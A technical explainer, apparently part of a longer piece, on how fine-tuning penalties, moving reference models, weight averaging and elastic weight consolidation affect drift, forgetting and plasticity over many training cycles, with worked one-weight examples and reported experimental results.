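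The more useful missing run starts from the latest checkpoint and keeps the initial model as the reference. If the trait still climbed, the accumulated weights would be responsible. If it levelled off, the anchor would be responsible. All four runs should train on the same recorded answer pairs, because otherwise a small early difference between models would change the data for every later cycle. The researcher should also repeat the runs with longer training in each cycle, so that the penalty has time to act.

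A further control would test how much of the drift comes from the preference data. Both answers in each pair would come from the latest checkpoint, and a coin toss would decide which one to prefer. The pairs would then favour no trait, so any remaining trend would come from the training procedure. In one variant, Roe and colleagues drew the rejected answers from the checkpoint two cycles back instead of the initial model, and traits still amplified. They expected this because the older checkpoint usually expresses the trait less than the latest one, so the pairs still favour the trait.

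In supervised training, continuing from the latest checkpoint is not enough by itself to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on its own synthetic documents without restarting it and found no significant amplification. They also continued chat training for hopelessness in settings where the trait had amplified before. With the old seed model, it grew again in 16 of 30 continued attempts, compared with 20 of 30 that restarted every cycle. With a retrained seed model, it grew in none.

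The formula for the ideal result helps explain why. A model that learns to imitate its own outputs already matches its target, so apart from sampling noise the data don't change it. DPO pairs that always favour the newer model push in a consistent direction. The experiments therefore support the claim that traits amplify reliably when training both continues from the last checkpoint and uses data that keep favouring the same change, which is narrower than the claim that moving anchors cause drift. User feedback could supply such data if people consistently prefer agreeable answers, which is why Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a natural candidate.

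### Combining two anchors

A developer can also penalize distance from both the original model and the latest checkpoint. Let L0 be the strength of the penalty toward the original weight θ₀, and L1 the strength of the penalty toward the last checkpoint, θ_old. In the one-weight model, each update minimizes

(a/2)(θ − c)² + (L0/2)(θ − θ₀)² + (L1/2)(θ − θ_old)²

At the minimum the three pulls cancel, which gives

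θ_new = (a·c + L0·θ₀ + L1·θ_old) / (a + L0 + L1)

The weight stops moving when θ_new equals θ_old. Setting them equal makes the L1 terms cancel and leaves the limit

θ* = (a·c + L0·θ₀) / (a + L0)

which doesn't contain L1. Subtracting θ* from both sides of the update shows how quickly the weight gets there:

θ_new − θ* = L1/(a + L0 + L1) × (θ_old − θ*)

On a fixed task, L0 alone therefore sets how far the weight can go, and L1 changes only how fast it gets there. With a = 1, L0 = 1 and L1 = 8, the weight converges to the point halfway between θ₀ and c, and each update covers a fifth of the remaining distance. The table shows how much of the gap between θ₀ and c the weight has closed, with a = 1.

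| L0 (original) | L1 (last checkpoint) | 1 update | 10 updates | 50 updates | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 10% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 98 | 1% | 9.1% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 10% | 63% | 91% | 91% |
| 0 | 9 | 10% | 65% | 99.5% | 100% |

Four of the five settings give exactly the same first update, so a developer who tested only one update could not tell them apart.

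The same reasoning gives a limit for losses of any shape. Suppose that the slope of every task's loss is at most G, and that each update trains until the three pulls cancel. If d is the distance from the original weights, then

d_new ≤ (L1·d_old + G) / (L0 + L1)

A model that starts at the original weights therefore stays within G/L0 of them, regardless of the number of updates or the order of the tasks. With G = 1 and L0 = 10, the limit is 0.1. Without the penalty toward the original weights, the limit grows by G/L1 with every update.

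In the mixed penalty of He and colleagues, the share α that applies to the original model plays the same part as L0.

The penalty toward the original also erases what the model learned from later tasks. Suppose again that the model trains on 50 tasks with different optima in sequence, with a = 1, L0 = 1 and L1 = 8. The final weight is then 50% original, 40% the first 49 tasks combined and 10% the latest task. With a moving anchor and λ = 9, the original's share was only 0.5%. Under either scheme, a task makes up 10% of the weight just after the model learns it. Ten updates later, its share is 3.5% with the moving anchor alone and 1.1% with both anchors.

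The combined penalty weakens what earlier fine-tuning taught, even if later tasks don't conflict with it. If later data do not constrain a weight at all, a moving anchor leaves it where it is, but the combined penalty keeps pulling it back toward its original value. With L0 = 1 and L1 = 8, only 31% of its displacement remains after ten updates. In return, the original model's safety training keeps at least half of its influence on any weight whose curvature is at most L0. Where the curvature is 100, repeated updates approach a limit 99% of the way to the new task's optimum, so a uniform L0 gives little protection in the directions that new data constrain most.

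### Elastic Reset

Developers have tried several other ways to combine an old model with a new one. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps a running average of the weights during reward training. At intervals, the method replaces the model with the average, then resets the average to the original model. Most reward training at the time relied on a KL penalty toward the original model.

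One test trained two translation models together, from French to English and from English to German, using only French and German text. The reward depended on the German, so the English could deteriorate unnoticed. Reward training alone reached 33.2 for the German on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, while the English fell to 29.6. Elastic Reset reached 32.9 for the German and 36.3 for the English, the same English score as a French-to-English model with no further training. A KL penalty kept the German at 33.2 but let the English drop to 30.8.

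In a larger test, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to answer technical questions. Before reward training, it solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. After standard reward training with a KL penalty, it solved 7.8%. After Elastic Reset, it again solved 11.0%, and its reward rose slightly more than with the standard method.

They also tried each kind of reset separately while training a small model to write positive film reviews. Resetting only to the average worked better at low reward, and resetting directly to the original model worked better at high reward, where drift was greater. Elastic Reset did better than either one alone.

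These were single training runs with two resets each, so they provide little evidence about a long chain of updates. It is also unclear how much of the original the average retains. In the translation test, the formula reduces the original's share by 1% at each training step, so almost nothing would remain after the 23,000 steps between resets. The average would then be a smoothed copy of the recent model, and resetting to it would not bound the drift. This doesn't explain why returning the average to the original helped in the film-review test.

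### Averaging after each task

*Soup to Go* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) proposed sequential fine-tuning averaging, which averages the model being trained with the model from before the current task, weighting them equally by default. It does this at the end of each task and, in most versions, at least once during training. The model averaged at the end of a task becomes the earlier model for the next one, so the anchor moves with each task.

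In the one-weight model, training fully on a task and then averaging once with the weight from before the task closes half the gap to the task's optimum. A moving anchor with λ = a would do the same. Averaging halves the movement in every direction, including steep ones where an ordinary penalty allows a large change. But it doesn't stop steady drift. After twenty tasks with the same optimum, only about a millionth of the original gap would remain.

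Kleiman and colleagues tested the method on an image model that learned 20 tasks in sequence, each with about five classes. They ran one sequence on food photographs and another on general images. Final average accuracy was about as high as with rehearsal, in which stored examples from old tasks made up 5% or 10% of the training data. Averaging shortly before the end of each task as well as at the end worked better than averaging only at the end.

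Training on all tasks at once reached 84% on the food photographs and 80% on the general images, well above any of the sequential methods. The language experiments used pairs of subjects, such as mathematics followed by law, so they do not show what happens over a long sequence.

### Updating the reference on a schedule

In preference training, some developers move the reference model on purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a "stale reference" problem, in which the penalty for leaving a fixed reference grows as the model improves and eventually prevents further improvement. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* introduced trust-region DPO, which updates the reference during training. The paper suggests that DPO's loss flattens as the model separates preferred answers from rejected ones, which makes early mistakes hard to reverse. Resetting the reference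 makes the loss steeper again, but it also lets pairs the model has already learned push it further, as in the one-weight ratchet.

On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with ordinary DPO won 18.2% of comparisons after a correction for answer length. Replacing the reference every 32 steps raised this to 27.7%, and blending 80% of the current weights into the reference at every step raised it to 27.3%. The paper took the ordinary DPO score from earlier work with the same set-up.

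On a smaller model, a moving reference preserved quality better than a fixed one at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The best results came at larger divergences. The moving reference therefore reduces the harm from moving away from the starting model, but doesn't keep the model close to it.

Frequent resets of the reference could make training worse. On a dialogue dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter model whose reference was reset every 64 steps won 29.6% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 51.0%. With a reset every 512 steps, it won 41.8% and lost 34.2%. On the Llama model, intervals shorter than 16 steps made training unstable.

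In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba replaced the fixed anchor in reinforcement learning with a slowly changing exponential moving average of the weights, which gives recent weights more influence than old ones. They also derived conditions for stable training.

In the one-weight model, a slowly averaged anchor slows drift over a long chain but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a = 1, λ = 9, and the anchor moves a tenth of the way toward the new weight after each update. The anchor then closes 1% of its remaining gap to the target per update. The weight has closed 18% of its original gap after 10 updates and 45% after 50, compared with 65% and 99.5% when the anchor moves all the way to the new weight each time. The slow anchor eventually reaches the same target because it stops moving only when it equals the weight, where the penalty exerts no pull.

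*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined a supervised method that gives more weight to words the model already assigns high probability. Without an anchor, the model drifted progressively, which made training unstable. Adding a light KL penalty improved results in mathematics, medical knowledge and programming.

### Anchored Learning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a frozen model differently in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*. In their method, Anchored Learning, the frozen model is a copy that has already learned the new task through ordinary fine-tuning. Training then starts again from the model as it was before the task. Each of five rounds starts by blending the current model's predictions with the frozen copy's, with equal weight on each by default. The current model then learns to match that blend.

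Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between each blend and the current model is at most a fixed fraction of the divergence between the frozen copy and the current model. They also proved that the model converges to the frozen copy if each round matches its blend exactly and the blend averages probabilities. In that case, with equal weights, the starting model's predictions would have a weight of only 1/32 after five rounds. The method therefore limits the size of each step toward the newly trained model but does not keep the model close to the original over many rounds.

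The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that learned a set of synthetic mathematics problems. General ability is the average score on six other tests of knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

| Method | New task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.4% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning with a KL penalty toward a fixed model | 60.6% | 11.9% |
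| Ordinary fine-tuning, learning rate ten times lower | 93.0% | 49.6% |
| Anchored Learning | 93.6% | 53.3% |

Anchored Learning kept most of the general ability that its frozen copy had lost. The convergence proof doesn't explain this, because it implies the model should end up almost identical to the copy. One likely reason is that the training rounds use only the new task's inputs. The proof covers the model's predictions on those inputs, and nothing in training forces the model to match the copy's damaged predictions on other inputs.

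The fixed KL penalty did badly on both measures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between learning the task and staying near the original model. They report only one penalty strength, 0.2, and computed the penalty only on the new task's inputs. A stronger penalty, or one computed on general questions, might have preserved more.

They also trained the same model on three tasks in turn: mathematics, medical calculation and following instructions. After the third task, accuracy on the mathematics problems had fallen from 93.6% to 70.0% with Anchored Learning, and from 93.0% to 33.0% with the lower learning rate. Medical accuracy had fallen from 51.2% to 29.7% with Anchored Learning, and from 50.5% to 15.7% with the lower learning rate. General ability ended slightly lower with Anchored Learning, at 51.8% compared with 52.3%. Anchored Learning considerably reduced forgetting of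 the first two tasks, but losing 24 points on the first task after only two more updates would be serious in a longer chain. Training with Anchored Learning also took about 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

### Bounded drift and cumulative improvement

A penalty toward the original model limits good and bad changes alike. A strong one would hold back a large improvement in programming just as it would hold back growing sycophancy. Most of the practical schemes favour improvement. Sequential averaging, scheduled reference updates and Anchored Learning restrain each step, but none keeps a permanent pull toward the original. They suit a developer who wants to change the model a lot without breaking it, but they do not guarantee that early behaviour survives training that persistently pushes against it.

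In Roe and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original model protected best against drift, and they suggest limiting how many DPO cycles build on consecutive checkpoints. Training data can carry some of what a model has learned through a restart. In their supervised runs, bliss held roughly steady when each cycle used 250 or 1,000 sampled answers, and in some runs it persisted for 20 cycles, even though every cycle began from the initial model. A developer could pass on useful skills in the same way, but unwanted habits would carry over too, and the skills would fade with too little data.

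Another compromise is to replace the original anchor occasionally, after a thorough evaluation of the current model. In the one-weight model with a = 1, L0 = 1 and L1 = 8, 50 updates bring the weight halfway to its target. If the developer then adopts that model as the new original, the next 50 updates bring it to 75%, and another 50 to 87.5%. The drift is still unbounded in the long run, but it is limited between replacements, and the developer can evaluate the model before allowing more. That evaluation has to include a comparison with the very first version.

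Roe and colleagues also propose, but did not test, alternating DPO with supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset. Examples of the behaviour that a developer wants to keep would pull the model back mainly in the directions that affect that behaviour, leaving it freer to change elsewhere. A uniform penalty on the weights restricts changes equally in all directions, whether or not they affect that behaviour.

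## How elastic weight consolidation carries its penalty across many tasks

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared elastic weight consolidation (EWC), their importance-weighted penalty, with a uniform penalty. They tested both on images of handwritten digits, creating each new task by shuffling the pixels in a new fixed order. The uniform penalty reduced forgetting of the first task but constrained the network too much for it to learn the second well. With EWC, the network learned the second task and kept the first.

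### Two tasks

Ordinary training looks for one best setting of the weights. A Bayesian treatment instead gives every setting a probability and revises those probabilities as data arrive. If D₁ and D₂ are the datasets of two tasks, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D₁, D₂) = log p(D₂ | θ) + log p(θ | D₁) + constant

The left side is the log-probability of the weights θ given both datasets. The term log p(D₂ | θ) measures how well a model with those weights predicts the second dataset. For the usual training losses, it is the negative of the loss on that dataset. The term log p(θ | D₁) contains all the information about the weights that the first dataset provides. A developer who knew this term could discard the first dataset, train on the second, and still find the most probable weights given both.

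Nobody can compute p(θ | D₁) exactly for a large neural network, so EWC approximates it. Training on task 1 ended at the weights θ₁, where −log p(θ | D₁) is at a minimum. The slope there is zero, so near θ₁ the function is approximately a parabola that rises by half its curvature times the squared distance from θ₁. A distribution whose negative logarithm is a parabola is a Gaussian, and replacing p(θ | D₁) with this Gaussian is called the Laplace approximation.

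EWC then estimates the curvature with Fisher information, as van de Ven defines it in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025). For an input from the old task, the model samples an output from its own predictions. A weight's Fisher information is the squared derivative of that output's log-probability with respect to the weight, averaged over inputs and outputs. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose it because it matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives and can't be negative, so the penalty never rewards a weight for moving away from its old value.

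The Fisher information is an average per example, so the curvature for the whole task is the Fisher information times the number of examples, N₁. Huszár (2017) notes in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that the two match only when the model's predictions on the old task are nearly perfect.

The last approximation saves storage. The full Fisher matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. EWC keeps only the billion entries that concern single weights and treats the rest as zero. The second update then minimizes

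L₂(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₁,ᵢ)²

where Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i and θ₁,ᵢ is its value after task 1. The penalty strength λ takes the place of N₁. According to Huszár, the Laplace approximation tends to make the distribution too narrow when data are finite, and an adjustable λ lets the developer correct for that. If L₂ is an average over N₂ examples instead of a sum, dividing everything by N₂ turns the theoretical value of λ into N₁/N₂. A developer who taught refusals with 50,000 examples and tax law with 5,000 would start from λ = 10.

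Under the uniform penalty, moving 1,000 weights by 0.01 each is penalized as much as moving ten by 0.1 each. If the ten weights each have a Fisher information of 1 and the thousand each have 0.001, then with λ = 2 the penalty is still 0.1 for moving the ten but only 0.0001 for moving the thousand.

### The third task

Before training on a third task, the developer has two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and two sets of Fisher values from the first two tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that EWC could use two separate penalties or combine them into one, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. In their experiments on Atari video games, they added a penalty for each game, anchored at the network's weights when that penalty was added. A network that has learned 50 tasks this way has 50 penalties on every weight, each pulling it toward a different value.

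Huszár carried the Bayesian derivation one task further and got a different answer. The third update needs an approximation of p(θ | D₁, D₂). Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of this distribution is roughly the loss on task 2 plus the penalty toward θ₁, which is exactly what the second update minimized. Its minimum is therefore at θ₂, and its curvature is the sum of the curvatures from both tasks. The third update should minimize

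L₃(θ) + ½ Σᵢ (λ₁F₁,ᵢ + λ₂F₂,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ₂,ᵢ)²

The penalty for the third task has a single anchor, θ₂, the parameters learned in the second update. A penalty pulled that update toward θ₁, the parameters learned on the first task, so θ₂ already reflects the first task. Adding a second penalty anchored at θ₁ would count the first task's data twice.

Original EWC and Huszár's version have the same total penalty strength and differ only in where they centre the penalty. Original EWC's two penalties, centred at θ₁ and θ₂, act like one penalty with their combined strength, centred at a weighted average of θ₁ and θ₂. Huszár's single penalty is centred at θ₂.

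Suppose a model has one weight, every task has curvature 1 and every λ is 1. The three tasks have their optima at 0, 6 and 12.

| | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Single penalty at the latest weights | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Training on all tasks so far at once | 0 | 3 | 6 |

With separate penalties, the third update balances equal pulls toward 12, 0 and 3, and ends at their average, 5. With the single penalty, it balances a pull of strength 1 toward 12 against a pull of strength 2 toward 3, and ends at 6. Joint training also ends at 6, the average of the three optima. The separate penalties weight the optima of tasks 1, 2 and 3 by 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, whereas joint training weights them equally.

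The imbalance grows with the number of tasks. In this model, task 1 keeps half of the weight no matter how many tasks follow. Each later task k starts with a share of 1/k, which falls to 1/(k(k + 1)) at the next update and then stays there. After 50 tasks, the second task has 17%, the tenth has 0.9% and the 49th has 0.04%. The 49th task had 2% before the 50th was added, so a single update removed almost all of its influence.

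Huszár also showed how to keep separate penalties without the bias, by correcting the anchors. Each task's anchor is set so that its penalty, added to those of earlier tasks, is centred on the weights reached after training on that task. In the example, the anchor for task 2 becomes (2 × 3 − 1 × 0)/1 = 6, which is the task's own optimum, instead of 3. The third update then ends at the correct value, (12 + 0 + 6)/3 = 6. This version still stores a penalty for each task, but it lets the developer return to an old dataset by dropping its penalty and training on it as if it were new. The separate penalties also give a rough running estimate of how much performance on each old task has declined.

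### The reply and the evidence

Huszár published the criticism as a letter in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018, and the DeepMind team behind EWC replied in the same journal. The team agreed that the two forms of the penalty differ for more than two tasks, but defended its own form on practical grounds, calling the penalty "empirically valid" in the reply's title.

Good results with separate penalties do not rule out the bias, as Huszár had already pointed out. A developer who tunes λ for each task can offset the bias by giving later tasks more importance, and an automatic search might do this without anyone noticing. In the three-task example, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1.5 bring the weight to 4 after task 2 and to 6, the joint answer, after task 3. But these values work only for a sequence of three tasks, and after two tasks the weight is too close to the second optimum.

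Schwarz and colleagues compared separate penalties with a single decaying penalty on 50 tasks, each to recognize the handwritten characters of one alphabet. They tracked accuracy on the first alphabet while a network learned the other 49, and averaged the results over five choices of first alphabet. Retention did not differ significantly between separate penalties and a single penalty with a decay factor of 0.95. After one pass, average accuracy over all the alphabets was 67.3% with separate penalties and 70.0% with the single one, a difference well within the variation between task orders. For a network of 217,000 weights, the separate penalties required storing 11.1 million numbers, compared with 446,000 for the single penalty. Because they tuned λ for each method, the comparison shows that both can work but can't reveal the bias.

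They also saw a risk in Huszár's version. If the anchor moves to the latest weights, nothing holds the network near the weights it learned for its oldest tasks. They expected this to matter most on hard problems, where training stops before reaching the minimum that the derivation assumes. They showed the network forgetting older tasks in a test with five shuffled-digit tasks, using a small network whose training settings they deliberately left untuned.

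The one-weight example shows how such a mistake spreads. Suppose poor training on task 2 leaves the weight at 5 instead of 3. After task 3, the single penalty gives 7.33 instead of 6, while the separate penalties give 5.67 instead of 5 because the spring at θ₁ still pulls the weight back. Over a longer sequence, the single penalty has the smaller error. It dilutes the mistake along with everything else, leaving an error of 0.08 after 50 tasks, while the separate penalties keep the faulty anchor at 5 and the error stays at 0.67.

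A developer whose first task is refusing harmful requests may welcome the bias toward early tasks. Under separate penalties, the first task's share in the one-weight model is λ₁/(1 + λ₁), whatever strengths the developer uses later. With λ₁ = 9, that share is 90%, the same as with a fixed anchor of strength 9. Unlike a fixed anchor, separate penalties also preserve some influence from the tasks in between, but for most of those tasks it is very small.

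### Why this moving anchor need not ratchet

Huszár's version uses a moving anchor, which did not bound drift when λ was constant. In EWC, the penalty gets stiffer as the anchor moves, which can exactly offset the movement.

If every task's loss is exactly quadratic, the total loss of tasks 1 and 2 is also quadratic, and the position of its minimum and its curvature determine it up to a constant. Its minimum is at θ₂, and its curvature is the sum of the two tasks' curvatures. A penalty centred at θ₂ with that summed curvature therefore equals this total loss, up to the constant. Adding the loss of task 3 gives the total loss of all three tasks, so the third update ends where training on all three datasets together would have ended. The same holds for every later task.

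With one weight and equal curvatures, the stiffness λ before update t is t − 1 times the curvature a of one task. In the one-weight model, an update closes a/(a + λ) of the gap to the new optimum, which here equals 1/t. The second update therefore moves the weight half of the way and the fiftieth moves it a fiftieth of the way, so the weight is the average of all the optima so far. If the optima scatter at random around the original weight with standard deviation σ, the weight's typical distance from its original value falls to 0.14σ after 50 tasks. With a moving anchor and a constant λ of 9, that distance levels off at 0.23σ.

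The weight still moves if successive tasks keep pulling it in the same direction. If the first task has its optimum at the original weight and the next 49 all have theirs at c, the running average ends 98% of the way to c. Joint training on the same 50 datasets would give the same result, since 49 of them have their optimum at c. A recurring flaw in a reward signal would therefore count as new evidence in every cycle.

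The developer can resist such a push by giving the first task more weight. When curvatures differ, the result is the curvature-weighted average of the optima. If the original training counts as much as 100 later tasks, then 50 updates toward c close a third of the gap and 1,750 close 95%. A moving anchor with a constant λ of 99 closes a similar 39% of the gap after 50 updates, but over 99.9% after 1,750. The original's remaining influence falls roughly as one over the number of updates when stiffness grows, and exponentially when stiffness is constant.

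The equivalence with joint training holds only if the penalty uses the full curvature matrix, including the entries for pairs of weights, which EWC discards. Each update must also train to the minimum, and λ must match the amount of data in each task. A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the curvature of an old task changes as the weights move. Schwarz and colleagues note that the Fisher information of every old task should be recomputed at the latest weights, which they call infeasible. EWC instead keeps the estimate from the end of each task, and errors in that estimate can leave important weights unprotected.

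### Online EWC

Schwarz and colleagues added a decay factor, γ (gamma), to the single penalty and called the result online EWC. If S is the running total of Fisher information for a weight, update k uses γ × S_(k−1) as the Fisher term in its penalty. When the update is finished, the total becomes

S_k = γ × S_(k−1) + F_k

where F_k is the Fisher information of the task the model has just learned. With γ = 1, this is the single penalty without decay.

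Schwarz and colleagues added the decay factor to handle tasks that return. When a model trains on a task again, the running total already includes that task's contribution, so adding a new one would count the task twice. Removing the old contribution exactly would require storing each task's contribution separately, as in Huszár's corrected version. Schwarz and colleagues instead remove a fraction of the whole total before each update, so their method has to detect when the task changes but does not have to identify the task.

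They also rescale each task's Fisher information to a common size. Fisher values tend to be larger for tasks where the model is nearly certain of its choices, so without rescaling, those tasks would get more protection for that reason alone. A developer who wants refusals to count for more than later tasks would have to give them a larger weight.

*Progress & Compress*, the method that Schwarz and colleagues built around online EWC, applies the penalty only after a second network has learned the new task without it. The main network then learns to reproduce the second network's outputs, while online EWC protects what it learned from earlier tasks. *Generalized Variational Continual Learning* reaches online EWC by a different Bayesian route, as a limiting case of variational inference, which approximates the probability distribution over the weights by optimizing a simpler one. The derivation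 uses the actual curvature instead of the Fisher information.

For quadratic losses with the full curvature, online EWC is equivalent to training on all tasks together, with each old task's loss multiplied by γ once for every later update. With γ = 0.95 and equal curvatures, the running total of curvature levels off at 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times the curvature of one task. Before each update, the decay reduces this total to 19 times, so the update moves the weights 1/20 of the way to the new task's optimum. From then on, online EWC behaves exactly like a moving anchor with a constant λ of 19.

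With γ = 0.95, a task the model learned 50 updates ago keeps 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its original weight in the penalty. That weight halves about every 14 updates, which takes less than three days at Cursor's pace of one update every five hours. With γ = 0.99, which Schwarz and colleagues used in *Progress & Compress*, it halves about every 69 updates.

The table gives each task's share of the final weight in the one-weight model, with equal curvatures and λ = 1.

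| Penalty | First task, after 50 tasks | Latest task, after 50 tasks | First task, after 1,750 tasks | Latest task, after 1,750 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties | 50% | 2% | 50% | 0.06% |
| Single penalty, no decay | 2% | 2% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.99 | 1.5% | 2.5% | under 0.001% | 1% |
| Online EWC, γ = 0.95 | 0.4% | 5.4% | under 0.001% | 5% |

The latest task's share is the fraction of the gap that the update closed, so it measures how freely the model can still learn. Without decay, that fraction shrinks toward zero as the stiffness grows, but with decay it settles at 1 − γ and old tasks fade exponentially. Schwarz and colleagues consider some forgetting necessary because a fixed-size network has to make room for new tasks. They found that when a network returned to each task several times, a lower γ could raise its overall performance, since it could relearn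 what it had lost. A developer who teaches refusals only at the start does not get this benefit.

One remedy would be to exempt the first task from the decay and keep its anchor at θ₁, while using online EWC for all later tasks. Exempting only its Fisher information would not be enough, because the anchor would still move. With both changes, the scheme becomes the two-anchor penalty with Fisher weights, with the same limit on drift and the same restriction on later learning. The permanent penalty would protect only the weights that are important according to the Fisher information.

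## Why the accumulated penalty stiffens and new learning stalls

Without decay, the running total of Fisher information that EWC keeps for each weight never falls. The number of weights is fixed, so as more of them become stiff, fewer remain free to change when the model is trained on something new.

*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) quantifies how a stiffer penalty slows new learning. Let K be a weight's stiffness, the penalty strength times its accumulated Fisher information. Once K is much larger than the curvature of the new task's loss, an update moves the weight by about g/K and lowers that loss by about g²/K, where g is the slope of the loss at the anchor. If K matches the curvature of the old tasks' total loss, that loss rises by about g²/(2K). Doubling K therefore halves both the learning and the forgetting.

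### Random patterns in a layer of fixed size

Kirkpatrick and colleagues analysed a problem that can be solved exactly at every step. A network must associate each random pattern of binary inputs with a random binary output. Each pattern is a separate task, and learning one does not help with any other.

*NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) rederives the result for a network with a hidden layer of M neurons. The weights into the hidden layer are random and fixed, so only the M output weights learn. Each pattern activates the hidden neurons about equally and adds 1/M, on average, to the Fisher information of each output weight. With λ = 1, each output weight has a stiffness of t/M after t patterns.

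The loss for a single pattern has a curvature of about 1 in one direction and zero in all others. Putting a = 1 and λ = t/M into the one-weight model's formula, a/(a + λ), gives the share of a new pattern that the network stores:

1/(1 + t/M)

When t is much larger than M, the share is roughly M/t.

New patterns also weaken old ones, because two random patterns overlap slightly. If plain gradient descent uses a learning rate that stores each new pattern in full, each one erases about 1/M of every earlier pattern. After t more patterns, the first retains (1 − 1/M)^t of its strength, or about e^(−t/M). With EWC, the erased fraction shrinks as the weights stiffen. Multiplying the fractions retained at each step shows that after t more patterns, every pattern from the first to the newest has the same strength, M/(M + t).

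Kirkpatrick and colleagues count a pattern as remembered if its signal exceeds the noise that the other patterns add to the network's answer. The table applies this rule to a layer with M = 100.

| Patterns seen | Strength of every pattern, EWC | Strength of first pattern, gradient descent | Remembered, EWC | Remembered, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 50% | 37% | 100, just at the threshold | about 42 |
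| 1,000 | 9% | 0.004% | 0 | about 35 |

With EWC, the signal-to-noise ratio is √(M/t) for every pattern, so all of them fall below the threshold together when t passes M. Plain gradient descent loses old patterns exponentially, but it always stores the newest ones at full strength, so about 35 stay above the threshold.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same crossover in a network of 1,000 weights, where EWC preserved more memories than gradient descent near capacity and fewer beyond it. They call the failure at saturation "blackout catastrophe", in which the network can neither retrieve old memories nor store new ones. They did not observe it in their experiments with digits and Atari games, and wrote that this was probably because those networks were well under capacity.

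Random patterns are close to a worst case because the tasks share nothing and each one uses all the weights. No method could make 100 output weights reproduce 1,000 arbitrary numbers exactly. If each task instead depended on a random 1% of the weights, 61% of the weights would be untouched after 50 tasks, but only 0.7% after 500. Tasks that reused the same weights would use up the untouched ones even more slowly.

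A different model predicts a steeper decline. *Non-Equilibrium Stochastic Dynamics as a Unified Framework for Insight and Repetitive Learning* (2026) treats learning as a particle that has to cross an energy barrier to reach a new solution, with training noise acting as temperature. The barrier grows in proportion to the number of tasks if they contribute similar and independent amounts of Fisher information. The crossing rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises. If each task raised the barrier by a tenth of the temperature, the rate after 50 tasks would be e^(−5), or about 0.7%, of its original value. This exponential decline applies when the weights have to cross a barrier to reach a new solution, while the 1/t rule applies when they can descend to it smoothly.

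### Fifty digit tasks in a small network

Raghunathan and colleagues also tested how a fixed-size network runs out of capacity by training small networks on a sequence of 50 shuffled-digit tasks. The networks had one set of outputs for all tasks and received no information about which task an image came from.

The researchers imagined a developer who expects only five tasks and so builds a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. They compared it with a network that starts at the same size but adds neurons as needed, and with a fixed network of 75 and 32 neurons, the largest size the growing network reached. All three used a penalty based on online EWC, and the researchers ran each with five random seeds.

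The effective number of plastic weights measures the remaining plasticity. It is the sum of 1/(1 + K) over all the weights, where K is a weight's stiffness. A weight with no stiffness counts as 1, a weight with K = 1 as a half and a weight with K = 9 as a tenth. In the one-weight model, 1/(1 + K) is the share of the gap that an update closes when the new task has a curvature of 1. The sum therefore overstates the plasticity of weights where the new task's curvature is below 1.

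Average accuracy on the tasks seen so far fell in all three networks. The 32-neuron fixed network lost accuracy and ran out of plastic weights fastest. The larger fixed network led at first, but the growing network overtook it in both accuracy and plastic weights within about ten tasks, before reaching its final size. The growing network finished with the highest accuracy, about 48%, compared with 10% for guessing.

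That is a poor score for an easy kind of image. Raghunathan and colleagues say it is meaningful only in comparison with the two fixed networks, and they expect a large fixed network would beat both the growing network and its matched control. They chose small networks because plasticity runs out sooner in them. They write that it also runs out in larger networks, but over longer sequences. Their experiments don't show how long a language model with billions of weights would keep its plasticity.

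The experiments also don't test the 1/t rule. The derivation sums the Fisher information of all tasks, but the experiments used a running average that gives 90% weight to the past and 10% to the latest task. If every task had the same Fisher information, this average would reach 65% of that value after ten tasks and 99.5% after fifty, then level off. Any loss of plasticity late in the sequence must therefore have another cause, such as a change in which weights the tasks use or in how large their Fisher values are. The researchers also cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.005 after the first task, which slows learning on every weight, stiff or not. And because they plotted average accuracy over all tasks, the curves don't show whether a drop comes from failing to learn new tasks or from forgetting old ones.

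In an extension to 100 tasks, the larger fixed network and the growing one ended with similar effective numbers of plastic weights, but the growing network was more accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that a new neuron is more useful than several old weights that are each partly free to change.

In another of their tests, a larger network did no better. They trained small networks on top of a frozen image model, on five tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. With EWC, a network of 82,000 weights reached 85.0% accuracy and one of 1.5 million reached 84.7%, so something other than capacity was the limit. Fine-tuning a large pre-trained model on a few related subjects is probably closer to this case than to the shuffled digits.

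### A learning rate that stops working

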